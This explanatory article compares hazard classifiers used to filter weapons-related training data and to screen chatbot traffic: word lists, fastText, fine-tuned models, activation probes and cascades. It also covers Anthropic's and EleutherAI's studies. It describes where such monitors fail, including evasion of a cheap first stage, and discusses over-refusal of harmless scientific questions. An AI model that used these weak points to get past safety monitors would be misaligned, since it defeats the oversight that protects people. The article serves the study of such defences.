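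The interval is wide partly because only four harmless proteins scored above the threshold. The same problem would arise for a text scorer at a strict threshold. To test whether the scorer follows topic, the developer would need thousands of harmless passages about the same subjects as the hazardous ones.

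## How do cheap classifiers compare with expensive ones?

A linear hazard score is cheap to run compared with most other classifiers, which range from word lists to the largest language models. More expensive classifiers can use more of the information in a text, such as the order of its steps, but few developers can afford to run them on every text. Many therefore use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier scores every text and a more expensive one checks only the texts that the first one flags.

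| Classifier | Information it uses | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Whether listed terms appear | Text searches on ordinary processors | Flags harmless text on a listed subject and misses unlisted wording |
| N-gram model | Words and short word sequences | Slightly more than a word list | Learns the format or source of its training examples |
| Linear classifier on a text encoder's embeddings | One embedding per passage | One pass through a small encoder, or almost nothing if the embeddings are already stored | Mistakes topic for hazard |
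| Activation probe | Internal activations of the monitored model | Almost nothing if that model is already running | Learns phrasing, or averages away a short hazard |
| Small fine-tuned model | The text in order, up to a length limit | One pass through a small model | Repeats the mistakes in its training labels |
| Large prompted model | The text, a written definition of harm and the model's general knowledge | One pass through a large model | Applies the definition too broadly, too narrowly or inconsistently |

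The table has no column for accuracy because the studies below used different test sets, so their scores can't be ranked against one another.

The usual n-gram model is fastText, which learns an embedding for each word or short word sequence and averages them. Unlike a text encoder's embeddings, these don't depend on context, so "an attack" has the same embedding in a weapons plan as in "an attack of asthma".

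Developers often use fastText to select well-written training data. *MiniCPM4* (2025) adopts it because it greatly reduces the compute needed for filtering, and calls its performance competitive "under certain conditions". In an example from *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), a fastText classifier that had learned good writing from question-and-answer data gave low scores to well-formed news text, apparently because of the text's format. A hazard direction can pick up academic style in the same way.

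### Anthropic's test of six filters

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared cheap and expensive classifiers on one task. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data that Anthropic's models learn from. They tried six methods:

- A list of dangerous names, which scores a document by how densely those names occur.
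- FastText, trained on harmful and harmless documents.
- A small language model, fine-tuned on harmful and harmless documents.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with written rules about harmful content.
- The same large model with rules that focus on a different aspect of these weapons.
- "Holdout loss", which compares how well two versions of a language model predict a document. Only one version has seen harmful documents, so if it predicts the text much better, the text probably resembles them.

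The team had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so it generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without the usual refusals. WMDP is a public benchmark about knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself.

The large prompted model had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model had 0.94. The other methods compared scored lower. The team left the name list out of this comparison because it covers only some harms.

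A gap of 0.02 is small for such a large difference in cost, but the test may have been too easy to show how much the classifiers differ in performance. Versions of one model wrote all the documents, using different sets of questions for the harmful and harmless documents, so a classifier could do well by recognising the subject.

An F1 of 0.96 is also a poor guide to performance on real training data. If half the test documents were harmful and precision equalled recall, the false positive rate would be 4%. At that rate, if one document in 10,000 were harmful, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be harmless, as in the single-stage calculation earlier.

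Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team scanned it with the small model. They also tried combining the small model with the name list as a parallel check, or with the large prompted model as a second step. They then trained new language models on the filtered data and tested the models' knowledge.

The large model's advantage disappeared. Adding it as a second step made the filter fail, and models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The small model alone worked better, and adding the name list brought no consistent improvement.

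Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a fine-tuned model can learn distinctions that are hard to put into a prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but the second step may also have released too many documents, since it only rechecks flagged documents and can't add any that the small model missed. None of this explains why the models would do better than with no filter at all, so that small increase may be chance.

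When the small language model alone filtered the training data, accuracy on the weapons questions fell by only 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. But guessing would give 25%, so the filter still removed a third of the models' advantage over guessing, without a significant loss on the harmless tests. The team didn't train models on data filtered with fastText, so we can't tell whether the small language model was worth the extra compute.

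### A word list and a small classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested a filter that needs less compute. It applies a word list, then a fine-tuned text encoder, and is meant to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models that anyone can download and modify.

The labels came mainly from two sets of papers collected for WMDP. One set has 24,453 papers containing "proxy knowledge", which is harmless but related to biological threats, and the other has 66,360 papers on general biology. The classifier thus learned to recognise subjects close to dangerous ones. This suits the filter's purpose, because a model without that background knowledge should be less useful to an attacker, but it doesn't test whether a classifier can distinguish dangerous text from harmless text on the same topic.

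Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, extracted scientific terms from the proxy papers for the word list. The final list has 6,178 terms. Many are harmless alone, such as "inactivated vaccine" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. A document must contain at least two listed terms to be flagged, and 8.42% of the documents in the main training set met that minimum.

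The flagged documents can then go to ModernBERT-Large, a text encoder that EleutherAI fine-tuned on about 198,000 documents. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, which a linear hazard score leaves unchanged. Because nearly all the labelled documents were scientific papers, the team had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, articles and exams. This makes it harder for the classifier to rely on the format of a journal paper.

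In tests, the word list flagged 98% of the proxy documents. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on another that also included web documents. The word list had already flagged all of the added web documents, so every harmless one counted as a false alarm and none of the others could be missed. Most of the remaining proxy documents came from the same collection as the papers used to build the list. The 98% is therefore weak evidence about how many relevant web pages the list misses.

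The list's false positive rate also depended heavily on which harmless texts were used. The numbers of test documents imply that it flagged about half the harmless documents in the first test set, most of which were about biology. On the main training set, it flagged fewer than one document in ten.

EleutherAI didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been very difficult. The team published random examples of documents that both stages had flagged, including a report on oil prices that mentioned a coronavirus variant, a page about a basketball tournament cancelled during the pandemic, and a question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. EleutherAI concludes that the false positive rate is probably high.

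The classifier used a very low threshold. It removed any document with a section that scored above 0.0105, which took out 4.96% of the documents in the final training phase. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%, and the word list alone would have removed 9.36%.

### Where the computation went

Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. About two-thirds of that was used to label text with Llama and to rewrite documents with a language model, and less than a third to run the small classifier over the flagged text. A small classifier can therefore depend on a lot of computation by larger models, although a developer does that part only once.

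Running a large model on the whole main training set would have been impractical. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, Llama 3.3 70B would need about 7 × 10²² operations to process the set's 500 billion tokens, while EleutherAI used about 3 × 10²² to train each language model. Running Llama on only the 8.42% of documents that the word list flagged would still have added roughly 19% to the training compute, assuming those documents were of average length. Either approach would add a smaller percentage for a company training a much larger model on the same text.

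The trained models are more useful than the test sets for comparing the two stages. The table gives their accuracy on two versions of the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, and their average on general tests.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Choices hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

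Adding the classifier barely changed how much proxy knowledge the filter removed. It helped by keeping more harmless text, which may have raised scores on the general tests. However, differences of one or two points between trained models could be due to chance.

In its summary of the project, EleutherAI takes these results as a sign that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That seems right for the abilities it tested. But its test of harmless biology excluded virology, which overlaps with WMDP, so it couldn't measure the loss in the field where a topic-based filter probably does the most damage.

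*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also found that inaccurate classifiers can work for filtering training data. Lowering the threshold made up for poor labels if the language model then had enough training computation, though it also removed more harmless text. Token classifiers could learn from weak labels and improve on them, while document classifiers could not. A developer can accept many false alarms when deleting documents, but not when refusing users' requests.

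### What a second stage does to false alarms

Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. Its first layer needed little compute and quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 passages were hazardous, and the scorer flagged 90 of them along with 53,995 harmless passages. If a classifier that uses more compute then rechecks every flagged passage and keeps 95% of the hazardous ones, 85.5 of them remain on average. Precision then depends on how many of the harmless passages it also keeps.

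| False alarms that the second stage passes | Harmless passages still flagged | Precision | Flagged passages per hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,400 | 1.6% | 64 |
| 1% | 540 | 13.7% | 7 |

Precision in the last row is 85.5 / (85.5 + 540), or 13.7%, about eighty times the 0.17% before the second stage. At two minutes per passage, a reviewer could check the remaining flags in about 21 hours, compared with 183 hours in the other case and about 1,800 hours with no second stage.

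The cascade also saves a lot of computation. The expensive classifier reads 54,085 passages, or 5.4% of the total. If it uses 100 times as much computation per passage as the cheap one, the cascade uses about 6.4 times as much as the cheap classifier alone, and about a sixteenth as much as running the expensive classifier on every passage.

Adding the second stage lowers overall recall from 90% to 85.5%, because it misses 4.5 hazards on top of the ten that the first stage had already missed. A developer can compensate by lowering the first threshold, but this sends more passages to the second stage, which takes more compute.

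### Why shared errors matter

The two rows in the table could describe the same second classifier. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of all harmless passages, or 9,999, when tested by itself. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, about 540 of those passages are ones the first stage also flagged, and precision is 13.7%. If both classifiers tend to flag harmless virology, the overlap might be 5,400 passages, and precision would be 1.6%.

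The classifier's own false positive rate is 1% in both cases, so testing it alone can't reveal the difference. The developer has to test it on harmless passages that the first stage has flagged. Those passages are also good hard negatives for training.

A cascade catches more hazards when its classifiers' misses overlap. Suppose that the first classifier misses ten of 100 hazards and the second would miss five if it read everything. The cascade catches 90 if those five are among the ten, but only 85 if none of them are. The best pair of classifiers for a cascade would therefore miss the same hazards but raise different false alarms, though a developer can rarely arrange that.

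Classifiers that learn from the same labels are likely to share errors, and a second check then adds little. Using a different kind of classifier doesn't solve this, because disagreements over labels affect every kind.

### Reusing what the chatbot has already computed

For chatbots, the expensive classifier is often a second language model that reads every message. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, adds about 25% to the running cost. In 2025 at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested ways to avoid this expense, described in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

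They trained classifiers to recognise requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. For comparison, they fine-tuned separate language models of several sizes on the same data. They tested four ways of reusing the monitored model:

- An averaged probe, which applies a linear classifier to the mean of the activations.
- A running-average probe, which scores each token, smooths the scores and keeps the highest.
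- A suffix probe, which adds a question about whether the prompt is harmful and reads the activations at the end of it.
- A retrained layer, which fine-tunes a copy of the model's last layer and reuses the computations of the layers before it.

All the classifiers were tested on the same prompts, so their results can be ranked. The measure was a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, and gives the range below 1% as much weight as the range above it. Ordinary AUC depends mostly on false positive rates too high to be practical, and this version avoids much of that problem.

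| Classifier | Assumed extra cost | Detection compared with separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which adds 0.6% |
| Running-average probe | 0.1% | Between models that add 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between models that add 2% and 9% |
| Retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a model that adds 25% |

The compute figures for the averaged probe, the running-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. Their order is still informative, since a probe clearly needs far less computation than a separate model.

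The first two probes were trained in the same way and differ only in how they handle a new prompt. For each token, the running-average probe computes

new average = 0.5 × token's score + 0.5 × previous average

and its final score is the highest average it reaches. If four neighbouring tokens in a prompt of 1,000 each score 1 and the rest score 0, the final score is about 0.94. The plain mean of the scores would be 0.004. One isolated token with a score of 1 would produce a final score of only 0.5. A weak result from an averaged probe may therefore reflect the averaging more than a lack of information in the activations.

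The retrained-layer classifiers also did much better on the test than their development results suggested. On prompts like the training data, their errors resembled those of much smaller models that did far worse on the test. Cunningham and colleagues think building on a larger model helped the classifiers handle unfamiliar prompts. As in Anthropic's filtering study, selecting a classifier by its score on synthetic examples could have led to the wrong choice.

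The team then used the cheap classifiers as the first stage of a cascade, with the largest model as the second. The cost is

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If f is 5%, a running-average probe gives a total of 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1% of the cost of using the largest model on everything. The retrained layer gives 9.25%. The best cascades cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance. When the budget was below 5% of the largest model's cost, the probe was the best first stage, because the retrained layer used up most of such a budget by itself.

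Some cascades even did slightly better than the largest model alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a lenient first stage remove many of the large model's false alarms but few of its correct detections. That fits the arithmetic above. But nobody had designed the test prompts to evade these classifiers, and a prompt that got past the probe would never reach the stronger model.

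Running many probes at once can still use a lot of memory, because each has a weight for every number in the activations. *GateWatch* (2026) replaces a probe with a short logical rule based on about four features extracted from the activations. Across 24 tasks, the rules were 80.5% accurate, compared with 81.7% for a probe using all of roughly 16,000 features, and used 99.98% less memory. A probe applied directly to the activations was more accurate than either. However, a person can read a short rule and perhaps notice that it detects a subject instead of a danger.

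### A cascade in production

The best evidence from a live service is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the system that Anthropic tested on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 2025 and January 2026. A linear probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's, determines whether the system refuses it.

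The table compares this system with three earlier ones, setting the computation of the oldest at 100.

| System | Relative computation | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a fine-tuned classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

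The reported fortyfold reduction in compute compares the last system with the single classifier for the whole exchange, which uses the most compute of the four. A newer model and better engineering had already cut the larger classifier's compute by a factor of three, so the probe and the cascade account for the remaining factor of about 14.

The first stage has to use very little compute because it reads all the traffic. In the third system, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one for the same text, but the larger one read only about 10% of the traffic, so the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total compute. A probe removes nearly all of that computation. For a model such as Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

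The system that uses the least compute refused only 0.05% of traffic, but that is about a third more than the single exchange classifier refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also compares the 0.05% rate with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original system. This comparison may overstate the improvement, since the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The measurements also come from different periods and in some cases different chatbots, so small differences between them mean little.

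Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, about a hundredth of the 5.4% in the base-rate example. If 100 exchanges in a million were hazardous and the system caught 90 of them, 410 of its 500 refusals would be mistakes, so its precision would be 18%.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system refused about one in 110 of those exchanges. Both figures are close to the more favourable case in the cascade calculation, in which the first stage flagged 5.4% of passages and the second also flagged 1% of the false alarms. We can't tell from these figures how many hazards the system missed, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained.

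At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations in a public collection, the best probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through harmful answers in about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 test exchanges. It did nearly as well as the classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining the two worked better than either alone. In separate tests, paid testers found one serious gap in the full system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single exchange classifier. Those counts are too small to show which is more reliable, but they give no sign that the full system, which is cheaper to run, is worse.

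The team also found less agreement between the scores of the probe and the external classifier than between those of two external classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked well. But they measured agreement on attempts to obtain harmful answers, so the result is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

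### Are accurate cheap classifiers hard to build?

Anthropic's results are strong evidence that classifiers can be accurate with little computation, despite some of the error rates reported earlier. A linear probe can detect nearly as much as a small language model while adding almost no computation. The earlier linear probes, trained on a few hundred questions, flagged about a third of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and scores based on text-encoder embeddings did poorly when the harmless examples resembled the unsafe ones.

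The probe needed little compute to run, but developing it took substantial resources. Anthropic generated the training data with its own language models, following written rules about what to allow and what to refuse. It then used a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 to label the exchanges for the probe, although ordinary labels from the synthetic data worked about as well. Human testers supplied thousands of exchanges for evaluation. A small laboratory or a preprint server would struggle to reproduce all this.

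Another limit is that the probe needs a language model's activations. Anthropic can read them because it runs the chatbot, which computes them anyway when it responds. Someone screening documents would have to run a language model over each one first, which removes most of the probe's savings in computation. A text encoder would need less computation, but the production results provide little evidence about how well a linear classifier on its embeddings would work.

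The low refusal rate also depends on the second stage. If Anthropic had refused everything that the probe sent to the second stage, it would have blocked 5.5% of traffic instead of 0.05%. A stricter threshold would lower that figure, and the probe performed well in tests at a refusal rate of 0.1%. However, the published production figures cover only the two stages together.

A topic-sensitive score is more useful when a second stage follows it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's system begins with a fast classifier that only determines whether a message is about biology, and sends those messages to a model that uses more compute. A hazard direction that mostly tracks topic could serve as the first stage, as long as the hazards belong to topics it detects. The cascade fails if the second model also relies on topic, because that model must distinguish dangerous biology from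 harmless biology.

A low average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate on one subject. If 1% of exchanges concerned biology and drew half the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 2.5% for biology. *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't report production refusals by subject, so its results can't show how often the system refuses harmless questions from a virologist.
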